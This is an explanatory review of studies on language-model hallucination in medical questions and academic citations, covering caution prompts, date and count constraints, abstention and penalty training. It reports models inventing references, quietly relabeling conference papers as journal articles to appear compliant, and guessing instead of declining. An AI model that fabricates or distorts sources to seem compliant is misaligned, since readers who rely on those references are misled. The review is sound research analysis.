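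The text around a false claim may make models more likely to repeat it. A later study from the same institution put more than a million prompts to nine models. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026), the models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, told HIT Consultant (2026) that the way a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. Training might explain this, because almost every test named in a real hospital note exists, so the text that follows hardly ever questions whether it does. If so, professional vocabulary would make an invention more convincing to a model, though these accounts don't separate the effect of vocabulary from that of the rest of the writing.

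### Invented terms in orthodontics

In a newer test, reported in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) used 100 questions about orthodontics, the branch of dentistry that straightens teeth. They put the questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B in May and June 2026. The models could not search and received no warning. Forty-five questions named something that does not exist. The invention was the subject of 20 of these questions. In the other 25, it was a detail in a realistic clinical question, such as a made-up bracket system listed among real ones.

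The study's headline figure is that 449 of the 500 responses, or 89.8%, contained a hallucination. Most of these were citations that software could not verify, including some that the databases may simply not cover. For invented terms, two smaller counts are more informative:

- 98 responses described a device or appliance that does not exist. That is 44% of the 225 responses to questions with an invented element.
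- 65 responses contained an error that could change a patient's treatment, mainly a description of a treatment protocol that does not exist. That is at most 29% of the same 225.

Both shares would be higher if each covered only the questions where its kind of error was possible, since a question about an invented award can't lead to an invented protocol under the study's rules. The rules were also crude, because a response about a made-up device or protocol counted as a hallucination if it had at least 500 characters and contained none of 36 expressions of doubt. A model could therefore invent a whole treatment, and the response wouldn't count as a hallucination if it included one of those expressions.

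The five models made errors that could affect treatment at similar rates, from 10% to 16% of all their responses. They also tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between responses to the same question was 0.83, where 1 would mean that all the models always succeeded or failed together. The scoring explains part of this correlation, because only some questions could produce such an error. But the correlation also fits the idea that some invented terms are much more convincing than others, whichever model a person uses.

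### Why a caution lowers the rate but does not remove the error

Omar and colleagues repeated their test with a one-line caution in the prompt. They warned the model that the information might be inaccurate and, as HealthDay describes it, told it to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating. In the Mount Sinai release, Klang said that this cut the errors "nearly in half". That reduction is larger than any effect of expert roles or "according to" prompts on accuracy. If the caution halved the rate exactly, a model that elaborated on half of the invented terms without it would still elaborate on a quarter of them.

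The caution contains no information about which tests and diseases exist. To respond well, a model has to detect signs that "serum neurostatin" is unknown and adjust its answer. The caution can make it adjust its answer on weaker signs, but it can't make the name look less plausible. The name looks plausible because "serum", "neuro" and "statin" all occur in real medical terms. Lindsey and colleagues found that familiar names can suppress a model's tendency to decline. Familiar word parts might do the same, though nobody seems to have tested this.

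An invented example shows what follows. Suppose that each term gives the model some impression of familiarity, which we can express as a number. The numbers for invented terms follow a bell curve around 0, those for real but rare terms follow one around 1.5, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The model explains any term above a threshold t and questions any term below it. Then

- share of invented terms explained = Φ(−t)
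- share of real terms questioned = Φ(t − 1.5)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A caution raises the threshold:

| Invented example | Threshold t | Invented terms explained | Real terms questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caution | −0.5 | 69% | 2% |
| Caution | 0.4 | 34% | 14% |
| Very strong caution | 1.65 | 5% | 56% |

The ordinary caution halves the number of invented terms that the model explains, but it also leads the model to flag a modest number of real terms as doubtful. A caution strong enough to prevent nearly all explanations of invented terms would make the model flag more than half of the real ones. The curves for real and invented terms overlap because the model has too little information to distinguish them. Raising the threshold for explaining a term doesn't reduce this overlap, but more information or a search for the term would.

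A real caution might do better than this if it also led the model to examine each term more carefully, which would help it tell real terms from invented ones. The published error rate can't show whether this happens, because it covers only the invented terms and would miss any rise in doubts about real tests and diseases. Such a rise is a reasonable concern, since adding citations to claims made some models in the experiment by Khurana and colleagues more accurate on false claims but less accurate on true ones. Mixing rare but real terms with the invented ones, and counting errors on both, would show how much of the improvement comes from better judgment.

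Omar and colleagues' caution combined three parts, and it is also unclear which of them works. "Use only clinically validated information" is a source constraint, but a closed-book model has no list of validated tests to consult. The other two parts seem likelier to account for the improvement. The reminder that the case may contain errors contradicts the assumption that every term is real, and permission to admit uncertainty gives the model an alternative to explaining the term. Until someone tests the parts separately, the result is weak evidence that a source constraint alone would protect a user from an invented term.

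## What happens when citations must be peer-reviewed, recent or numerous?

Advice on preventing invented references often consists of stricter citation rules. In Times Higher Education's *Safeguards against GenAI hallucination in literature reviews* (2026), three accounting academics offer a sample prompt that restricts the model to peer-reviewed journals indexed in Web of Science or Scopus, two large research databases. The prompt also requires an exact quotation from each article and the article's DOI, a permanent identifier that links to it online. The academics do not report testing the prompt.

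Many users also ask for recent papers or a minimum number of references. A closed-book model can appear to meet these demands without recalling a suitable paper, by writing 2024 as the year, naming a respected journal and listing as many papers as the user wants. An answer that appears to meet the demands may therefore contain no more real papers than one that ignores them, and possibly fewer.

### The same questions with five prompts

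Zhao and colleagues made the most useful comparison, putting the same 144 questions to four models with five different prompts. The questions asked what evidence supports a given claim. They came from six groups of subjects, including medicine, the humanities and computer science, with 24 questions in each. The models were Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two small open models, Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. None of them could search. The prompts were:

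- **Baseline:** write one paragraph with exactly five citations.
- **Date window:** do the same, but cite only work from a given span of years.
- **Survey:** write an overview that sorts the research into three or four approaches, with eight citations.
- **Non-disclosure:** write one paragraph with five citations, and do not claim access to memorized training documents. This imitates a policy that a company might set for a commercial writing assistant.
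- **All three:** combine the date window, the survey and the non-disclosure rule, with eight citations.

The 2,880 answers contained 17,443 citations. Software labeled each one existing, unresolved or fabricated, depending on how well it matched a database record. The table gives the existence rates in percent:

| Model | Baseline | Date window | Survey | Non-disclosure | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
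| Claude Sonnet | 38.1 | 11.9 | 47.5 | 34.9 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 | 1.9 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

In Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o, the date window lowered the share of citations that matched a real paper far more than either of the other two single constraints. That share fell by 26 percentage points for Claude (95% confidence interval 21 to 32) and to about one in 50 for GPT-4o. Yet at most 2.6% of any model's citations fell outside the window, so someone who checked only the dates would have concluded that the constraint worked.

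Most of the fall can't have come from the models distorting citations to real older papers by changing the year. Under the scoring formula, a citation with the right title and authors scores at least 0.80 whatever its year and venue, so the software would label it existing or unresolved, never fabricated. But the share labeled fabricated rose from 15.7% to 34.7% for Claude and from 28.1% to 45.1% for GPT-4o.

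The true fabrication rates are probably higher, since 16 of the 35 unresolved citations in the hand check were fabricated. If the same share were fabricated under every prompt, the date window would have raised Claude's fabrication rate from about 37% to 59% and GPT-4o's from about 50% to 69%. These estimates are rough, because 35 citations are a small sample and the share could differ between prompts.

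The non-disclosure rule had little effect. The existence rate fell slightly in all four models, but the fall was statistically clear only for GPT-4o and Llama, and barely so for both. Part of the fall may reflect the difficulty of checking citations, because the models left out DOIs more often under this rule, Llama most of all, and a real paper is harder to confirm without one.

Every model had its lowest existence rate when the constraints were combined, a result Zhao and colleagues stress. But the combination was hardly worse than the date window alone. Claude's rate was 10.6% with the combination and 11.9% with only the date window, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The date window seems to account for nearly all of the drop.

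These intervals are more trustworthy than those in most studies of invented references because Zhao and colleagues calculated them by resampling whole questions. Linardon and colleagues, for example, treated references in the same review as independent. The main statistical weakness is that Zhao and colleagues tested only one wording of each constraint, so asking for recent work in another way might give different rates.

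### Is the date rule or the recent literature to blame?

All 144 date windows ended in 2025, and half covered five years or less. So the prompt both added a rule and moved the request to the papers the models knew least about. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so they could have learned almost nothing published in 2025.

The second change could explain the entire fall. Suppose that Claude's references to recent papers are real 11.9% of the time, whether or not the prompt mentions dates. Let r be the share of its baseline citations that are recent, and e the existence rate of the older ones. Then

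0.381 = 0.119r + (1 − r)e

If half of the baseline citations were recent, 64% of the older ones would have to exist, which is plausible for well-known papers. The required percentage stays within 100% as long as no more than about 70% of the baseline citations were recent. In that case, the date window would only have removed older papers that Claude could recall, without making it worse at recalling recent ones.

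Results from Xu and colleagues support this explanation. Their prompts varied the field and the number of references but not the dates, and the share of invalid references still rose from 27.6% among those dated 2000 to 98.8% among those dated 2025. But an invented paper has no real publication year, so its date is the one the model generated. If models tend to give invented papers recent dates, these figures will make their knowledge of recent years look worse than it is.

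Recent papers are probably also hard for a model to recall, even when they appeared before its training ended. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 reproduced heavily cited papers more accurately, and a paper published a few months before the end of training has had little time to collect citations.

Asking the same questions with windows from different periods, such as 1996–2000 and 2021–2025, could separate the two effects. If sparse training data on recent papers is the cause, the older window should do little harm and might even raise the existence rate, since it would steer the model away from the years with the least coverage. If the rule itself is the cause, both windows should lower the rate by similar amounts. The first outcome seems much more likely, but Zhao and colleagues did not include an older window.

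As of late 2026, the four models are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. A newer model will have been trained on many more papers from 2020 to 2025, and those papers have had time to become better known. But no model has been trained on papers that appeared after its training ended, so a closed-book request for the latest research will always include a period that the training data doesn't cover.

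### Recent papers compared with influential ones

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, compared requests for recent papers with requests for famous ones in ten newer models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. The requests covered 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. One prompt asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and the other asked for key papers behind the most significant advances of 2020–2025. Each model answered each prompt three times, without search.

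Naser found that the models hallucinated 55.0% of the references when asked for influential papers and 74.1% when asked for recent ones. All ten models did worse on recent papers, by 12 to 24 percentage points, so the fall in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was probably not peculiar to four old models.

But the comparison included no neutral prompt that asked simply for papers on the topic, so the 19-point gap doesn't show the effect of adding a date window alone. Asking for influential papers is itself a constraint, and it steers the model toward papers it is most likely to reproduce accurately. Some of the gap may come from that request improving the results, rather than from the date window worsening them.

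The absolute rates are probably much too high, because Naser's matching was strict. A citation needed 80 out of 100 points to count as real, with up to 60 for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The title score depended on the number of different words that the cited and real titles shared, divided by the number of different words in both together. If a real title has ten different words and the model gives only the five before the colon, the title earns 30 points, so the citation scores 70 and counts as hallucinated even if everything else is right.

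Near matches like this were common. Of the citations that Naser classed as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model check 75 citations in that range by searching the web, and it judged 71 of them to be real. Lowering the threshold to 65 would reduce the overall hallucination rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. The paper gives the rates at this lower threshold for each model but not for each prompt, so the size of the gap between recent and influential papers is uncertain.

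(The overall rate of 41.7% is lower than the rate for either prompt, which looks impossible at first. The total of 69,557 citations apparently also includes answers in which the models chose papers from a list in the prompt, where they had less need to invent any.)

Both prompts also included the instruction "Only cite papers you are confident exist", yet the models still produced many references that Naser could not match. The sample prompt in Times Higher Education contains almost the same sentence. Naser tested no prompt without this instruction, so it may have helped somewhat. It also conflicted with the next instruction, which was to cite at least eight papers, whether or not the model was confident about that many.

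The two GPT-5 models seem to have handled this conflict differently from the rest. They gave at most about half as many citations as the other models and had the two lowest hallucination rates, 11.4% for GPT-5-mini and 23.3% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Naser suggests that training may have taught them to cite only when confidence is high. If so, part of their advantage comes from leaving out doubtful references rather than from having memorized more papers.

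Repeating a request may be a better safeguard than adding rules to it. Naser found that 28.6% of the references a model gave in only one of three runs were real, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in at least two. Invented references tend to differ from run to run because, unlike real papers, they have no stable trace in the model. Xu and colleagues also found that valid references recurred across runs more than invalid ones did. Naser's figures may overstate the benefit of repetition if they include the answers based on a supplied list, since a model would choose many of the same real papers from that list each time.

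### Does asking for citations cause fabrication?

Naser also had the models explain the same topics without citations. None of the 3,030 explanations contained a citation, and Naser concludes that citation hallucination is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic".

The result does not support this conclusion. Naser describes the control as a prompt that did not request citations, but its wording was "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and the user's question repeated the ban. The experiment therefore shows that the models can follow an instruction not to cite. A proper control would be a request for an explanation, with no mention of references.

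Even a proper control would show less than it seems to, because a text without citations can't contain an invented one. It would be more useful to know whether the model invents less overall when nobody asks for references, but Naser did not check the explanations for false statements.

In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different citation requirements, and checked the references against three databases. Invalid or inconsistent references were more common under stricter requirements. Unconstrained prompts led to unsupported claims about concepts more often than to fabricated citations.

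This suggests that strict citation rules partly change the form of the errors instead of just adding to them. Some forms are worse for readers than others. If a text about vitamin D cites a nonexistent trial, anyone who looks for the trial will discover the problem within minutes. If the text misdescribes how vitamin D acts on bone and gives no source, the reader has nothing to look up. A careful reader might therefore prefer the version with citations, even though more of them are false, but a reader who never checks references will find it too convincing.

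The evidence for this trade-off is thin. The 36 documents average nine per system, so a few bad ones could change the result. The pattern may also arise simply because a document with few references has few chances to include an invalid one and leaves more of its statements unsourced. Davis and Mahmoud reasonably conclude that hallucination depends on how a task is structured as well as on the topic's difficulty, but larger experiments are needed to show how strong the effect is.

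### Asking for more references

If models start inventing once they run out of papers they know, longer lists should contain a larger share of inventions. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking nine open models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 topics in computer science. Every model's titles became less accurate as the number rose. The figures below are averages over the nine models:

| References requested | Titles correct | Correct titles per list | Wrong titles per list |
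|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.7% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 35.6% | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 15 | 30.1% | 4.5 | 10.5 |

Asking for 15 references instead of 5 added about two correct titles and nearly eight wrong ones. The longer list might be worth requesting for someone who intends to check every reference, but it is a poor choice for pasting into an essay.

Accuracy also depended on a reference's position in the list. The first two references were the most reliable, then accuracy fell sharply at the third and stayed about level. Chen and colleagues infer that models use up their most reliable memories early. But the steady accuracy from the third reference on suggests that models mix real and invented papers throughout the rest of the list. Shortening a long list would therefore remove many invented papers but still leave some.

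Other results on list length are mixed. In preliminary tests, Niimi noticed that GPT-4.1 invented more papers when asked for many at once, and so asked for only five at a time. Xu and colleagues found no consistent effect, but their shortest lists had 10 references, well above the length at which Chen and colleagues saw the sharpest fall. The 13 models Xu and colleagues tested were also mostly larger, and a model that can recall more real papers should be less affected by a request for 20.

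The effect of the survey prompt in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues depended on the model. The prompt asked for eight citations instead of five, and Claude's existence rate rose from 38.1% to 47.5%. Multiplying these rates by the number of citations gives about 1.9 real references per answer at baseline and 3.8 in the survey. The share of Claude's citations labeled fabricated hardly changed. By the same calculation, Qwen's real references fell from about 0.45 per answer to 0.15, even though it wrote more citations.

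Running out of known papers can't explain Qwen's result, because a model that had run out would still give the papers it knew. The share of real references would fall, but their number would not. Something else about the survey prompt must have made Qwen worse, perhaps the extra work of sorting the research into approaches. That sorting may have helped Claude, since the papers that define an approach tend to be famous. The survey prompt changed both the task and the number of citations, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

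Combining the survey with a date window eliminated Claude's gain. This fits the idea that the survey helped by steering Claude toward well-known papers, since few papers from the last five years are that well known. People who ask a chatbot to draft a literature review often want both wide coverage and recent work.

### Asking for peer-reviewed sources

None of these experiments isolates the effect of asking for peer-reviewed sources. Davis and Mahmoud found more invalid references when the requirements were stricter, but that doesn't show the effect of this one requirement. Linardon and colleagues asked for peer-reviewed sources in every prompt, and about 20% of GPT-4o's references were still fabricated, but they didn't test the same prompts without that request.

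Requiring peer-reviewed citations is unlikely to help much in a closed-book setting. The model can only draw on its training to determine whether a paper passed review, and the venue is among the details it reproduces least accurately. In the 15-reference lists that Chen and colleagues collected, no model got more than 38.6% of venues right. Asking for journal articles can even lead a model to cite a real conference paper with a false journal, as happened with the Autoformer reference.

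The Times Higher Education prompt also restricts the model to journals in Scopus or Web of Science, which has the same weakness as asking for peer review. Its requirement for an exact quotation from each article is riskier. In the Wikipedia experiment by Weller and colleagues, asking for a direct quote lowered ChatGPT's accuracy more than any other wording they tried. But the prompt also rules out citing a paper the model can't quote, which might make it leave out papers it barely knows.

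Asking for DOIs is worthwhile because they let the reader check references quickly, though it doesn't make the references more reliable. The DOIs themselves are often wrong. In the 15-reference lists, between 6.4% and 53.5% were correct, depending on the model. The check works only if the reader follows the link and compares the title, since a false DOI can lead to a real article on another subject.

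The most promising line in the prompt is the instruction to return fewer papers rather than invent any. Every other rule adds a condition that the model may be unable to meet, but this one lets it give a short list instead of filling a quota when it can recall only three suitable papers. The instruction's effect depends on whether the model can distinguish real references from invented ones. The results from Naser's prompts are not encouraging on that point, though those prompts called for eight papers regardless.

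## What do models do when no real source satisfies the instruction?

Most prompts don't tell the model to return fewer papers rather than invent any. Suppose a user asks for journal articles about a forecasting method, and the only papers on it that the model can recall appeared at conferences. It can respond in four ways:

1. Break the constraint openly, by citing a real conference paper as a conference paper.
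2. Distort a real paper, by citing the conference paper but naming a journal as the place of publication.
3. Fabricate, by citing a journal article that doesn't exist.
4. Decline, by saying that it knows of no suitable article or by giving a shorter list.

A user can see at once when a model has declined or broken the constraint, but distortion and fabrication appear to satisfy the instruction until someone checks the reference.

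### Asking for journal articles in a field that prefers conferences

In Niimi's 2026 experiment, two recent models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, divided their answers among the first three responses. Each model had to list ten articles on each of 25 computer science topics, such as diffusion models and federated learning. Niimi chose the field because its researchers publish mainly at conferences, which makes a demand for journal articles hard to meet.

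Each model did this once with reasoning, meaning that it worked through the problem in writing before answering, and once with reasoning turned off or, for Gemini, set to the minimum. Twenty students looked up the references in Google Scholar. Each column of the table covers 250 references:

| | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
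| Constraint broken | 187 (74.8%) | 33 (13.2%) | 165 (66.0%) | 65 (26.0%) |
| Distorted into a journal article | 12 (4.8%) | 27 (10.8%) | 17 (6.8%) | 32 (12.8%) |
| Invented | 20 (8.0%) | 27 (10.8%) | 15 (6.0%) | 30 (12.0%) |
| Remainder | 31 (12.4%) | 163 (65.2%) | 53 (21.2%) | 123 (49.2%) |

With reasoning, both models broke the constraint far less often (P < 0.001) but distorted more papers (P < 0.05 for each model). Both also invented more references, though this increase was significant only for Gemini. The tests treat all 250 references as independent, but the models wrote them in lists of ten, so the smaller differences are less certain than the P-values suggest. Both models changed in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring.

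Niimi concludes that reasoning models "trade honest constraint violations for detection-resistant distortions". The last row of the table suggests a milder reading. Under Niimi's definitions, the remainder should be real journal articles, some with errors in the details. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave 154 fewer references that broke the constraint, but 15 more distorted and 7 more invented ones, so real journal articles apparently took the other 132 places. For Gemini, they took 70 of 100 places. Suitable articles therefore existed for many of the topics, and reasoning mostly helped the models produce them.

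Niimi also scored each reference for accuracy, whether or not it came from a journal. With reasoning, the number of fully accurate references rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini. Users who can use only journal articles would probably do better with reasoning in both models, provided they check the list, but those who would accept conference papers would do worse with reasoning in Gemini.

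### How a conference paper acquires a journal

The Autoformer reference came from a model with reasoning turned on. Here it is next to the true record:

| | True record | Model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Title, authors, year | Autoformer, by Wu, Xu, Wang and Long, 2021 | the same |
| Published in | *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* | *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering* |
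| Volume | 34 | 35 |
| Issue | none | 10 |
| Pages | 22419–22430 | 1–15 |

Once the model has named a journal, it also has to change the volume and page numbers, because the real ones belong to the conference proceedings.

The form may have contributed to the distortions. It had spaces for a journal, volume, issue number and pages, and the prompt required the model to fill them all. The conference record has no issue number, so even a model that ignored the demand for journals would have had to make one up. Informer, another forecasting paper, appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, which do have issue numbers, and a model without reasoning gave the reference correctly, down to the pages. But the form was the same with and without reasoning, so it can't explain why reasoning roughly doubled the number of distortions.

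Niimi argues that the model must have memorized Autoformer's true record, because the paper is heavily cited, and then changed it to fit the constraint. This is plausible but unproven, since Niimi did not ask the same model where Autoformer appeared without requiring a journal. Chen and colleagues found that models also get venues wrong without restrictions, so the model may have recalled the venue incorrectly.

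Of the 57 references that the two models invented when using reasoning, 25 were supposedly surveys or reviews and 19 were supposedly in journals of the IEEE, an engineering society. Niimi points out that a plausible review is easy to make up, because adding "a comprehensive review" to almost any topic gives a believable title, and a journal that covers many subjects could have published it. A review with a generic title in a very broad journal is therefore a good reference to check first.

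Every version of the prompt required journal articles, so the experiment shows how reasoning changes the response to that constraint but not how much fabrication the constraint causes. The prompt also ruled out declining, so models could express doubt only through a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each reference, and Niimi classified the references without considering these scores.

### Why guessing can score better than declining

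A model may guess even when the prompt allows it to decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues blame the usual scoring, in which only a correct answer earns a point, for encouraging models to guess. Declining to answer earns nothing, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being correct raises the average score. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

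Now suppose that a wrong answer loses L points. The average score for guessing becomes

p − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%.

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a model for ten references when it can recall only six real ones. The model could guess the other four, each with a 5% chance of matching a real paper.

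| Scoring | Gives six references | Gives ten references |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6 | 6 + 4 × 0.05 = 6.2 |
| One point off for each wrong reference | 6 | 6 + 4 × (0.05 − 0.95) = 2.4 |

Without a penalty, the padded list scores slightly higher, although nearly all the added references are false. With the penalty, the short list scores much higher than the padded one.

Real test results show the same conflict between accuracy and reliability. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short and mostly obscure factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini would rank higher on accuracy. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% and GPT-5-mini on 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions.

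The researchers then told GPT-5-mini never to decline. It answered 21.8% of questions correctly and 76.7% incorrectly, which is about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions than without the instruction. A prompt like Niimi's, which rules out "I don't know", might have a similar effect even on a model that otherwise declines readily.

The argument about scoring shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not that this incentive explains any particular guess. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini come from the same company and are subject to the same public rankings, yet one declines about 24 times as often as the other. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage guessing.

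Scoring also can't explain why the model lacks the right answer. Kalai and colleagues address that with a separate argument about the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model's error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays should be at least about the share of those facts that occur only once in its training text. This account doesn't fit references well, because most papers are mentioned several times, in other papers' reference lists and on their authors' web pages, yet models often invent references. The researchers suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing publication titles.

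### What permission to decline gains and loses

Niimi recommends that prompts explicitly allow "I don't know" or another fallback answer when the model can't meet the constraint, but did not test this. Other researchers have tested it on factual questions and found that it can have a very large effect.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) put 500 trivia questions to 12 versions of small open models. With no instruction, they declined 4% of the questions on average. Adding "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'" raised this to 55%. Moon also told the models to decline if they were less than 75% likely to be right. They declined only 20% of the questions with this instruction alone, but 91% when Moon added "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'".

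Declining this often is very costly. The next table gives approximate results per 100 questions, with a stated threshold of 50% in the second row:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told never to decline | 47 | up to 53 | few |
| Told to answer or say "I abstain" | 6 | 1 | 93 |
| Software decides which answers to keep | 33 | 13 | 54 |

The "I abstain" line removed nearly all the wrong answers, but also about 41 of the 47 right ones. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the line has a net score of 5, slightly better than guessing every time, which scores −6 or a little better. In the software's version, the model first answered every question and then judged whether its own answer was correct. The software turned that judgment into a probability and kept the answer only if the probability was above 50%. This did much better, with a net score of 20.

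The software's result somewhat overstates how well it works, because Moon worked out the probabilities using the correct answers to questions from the same set. When the software applied probabilities from one set of questions to a harder set, it did worse than the "I abstain" line at a 75% threshold.

With the "I abstain" line in place, the rate at which the models declined to answer fell by 0.8 points when the confidence threshold was raised from 50% to 90%, though it should have risen. They seem to have reacted to the words "I abstain" rather than to the threshold. Larger models can make similar mistakes. Moon cites a finding by Kumaran and colleagues that GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

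The effect also varies widely between models. Moon gave eight other open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the "I abstain" line and a 75% threshold. They declined between 40% and 98% of the questions, depending on the model, so the instruction could make some models nearly useless.

Results for the strongest commercial models are mixed. Kalai and colleagues told four of them how much credit they would get for declining to answer, and they declined more often when the credit was higher. When declining earned half a point, equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, stating the rule improved the net score by 3 to 20 points per 100 questions. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher.

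Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that penalties hardly changed how models answered. They told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and that "I don't know" was allowed. Whatever the penalty, the models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100 points, 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones would score 90 − 1,000 = −910. The choice of questions probably explains part of the disagreement with Kalai and colleagues. Mohamadi and colleagues used school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, where a model can always work out some answer, whereas SimpleQA tests obscure facts that a model either recalls or doesn't.

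A check for consistency worked better than an announced penalty. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the procedure counted the question as declined. These figures, per 100 questions, follow from their published scores:

| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
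|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

GPT-5 lost 7 right answers and avoided 30 wrong ones, a much better trade-off than the "I abstain" line produced in the small models. This result is also consistent with Naser's finding that references that recur across runs are much more likely to be real.

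None of these experiments involved requests for references or combined permission to decline with a source constraint. Permission would probably reduce fabrication in such requests too, since the model could decline instead of giving a false reference. The size of the effect is unknown, as is the number of real references the user would lose.

### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override a habit of answering that models acquire in training, so they changed the training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training adjusts it towards the responses that score well. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer lost a fixed penalty. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems, in percent:

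| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | almost none | 88.6 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 | about 6 | 93 |
| 10 | about 63 | 2.75 | 34.4 | 95.8 |

The one-point penalty removed almost half of the wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by only one point. The ten-point penalty removed three-quarters of the wrong answers but lowered the share of right answers by about 26 points. A developer would choose between them based on how much harm a wrong answer does. Training a single model to adjust to the penalty given in the prompt worked less well, because its behavior changed only slightly when the penalty changed.

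The right penalty for wrong answers can be hard to find. *Honesty Is a Race (2026)* trained a small model that initially got 70.1% of its answers right. Answering breaks even at a penalty of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy, so the break-even penalty was 0.701 ÷ 0.299, or about 2.3 points. With a penalty 1.25 times as large, the model still answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy improved during training and made answering worthwhile again. With a penalty four times the break-even value, it had to be right 90% of the time for answering to be worthwhile. It reached at most 80%, and stopped answering within 80 training steps.

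Rewarding a model for declining can go wrong in a similar way. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined far too many of them and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. Adding the penalty restored much of the accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" could reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

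This kind of training needs software that can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is why researchers often use mathematics. References can be checked against publication databases in much the same way, though with the matching errors that affect existence rates, so it seems feasible to penalize a model for references that match nothing. The penalty would also have to cover wrong venues and dates, or the model might learn to cite real papers with false details instead of inventing papers.

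### Is the model telling users what they want to hear?

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it says what the user seems to want to hear even when that is false, such as by agreeing with a mistaken opinion. Niimi suggests that a model shows a related behavior, "constraint-based sycophancy", when it distorts a paper to meet a constraint, since it puts appearing to comply ahead of being accurate.

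Training could plausibly produce this behavior. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained on such ratings could learn that people prefer a complete list of journal articles to an admission that the best papers appeared at conferences.

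Models tend to answer a flawed request without mentioning the flaw. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) included questions that lacked information needed to answer them. Models still gave 471 answers to these questions, but noted the missing context or stated their assumptions in only 27. Across all the questions, models expressed no doubt in 75.3% of their wrong answers. This is consistent with a tendency to please users, but also with models having no usable sign that anything was wrong.

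Niimi did not examine the models' written reasoning, which might have shown whether they recognized a conference paper and relabeled it. The counts also give the idea only limited support, because most of the references that stopped breaking the constraint seem to have been replaced by real journal articles, as the user asked. Following an explicit instruction to fill in every field is also different from guessing what would please someone.

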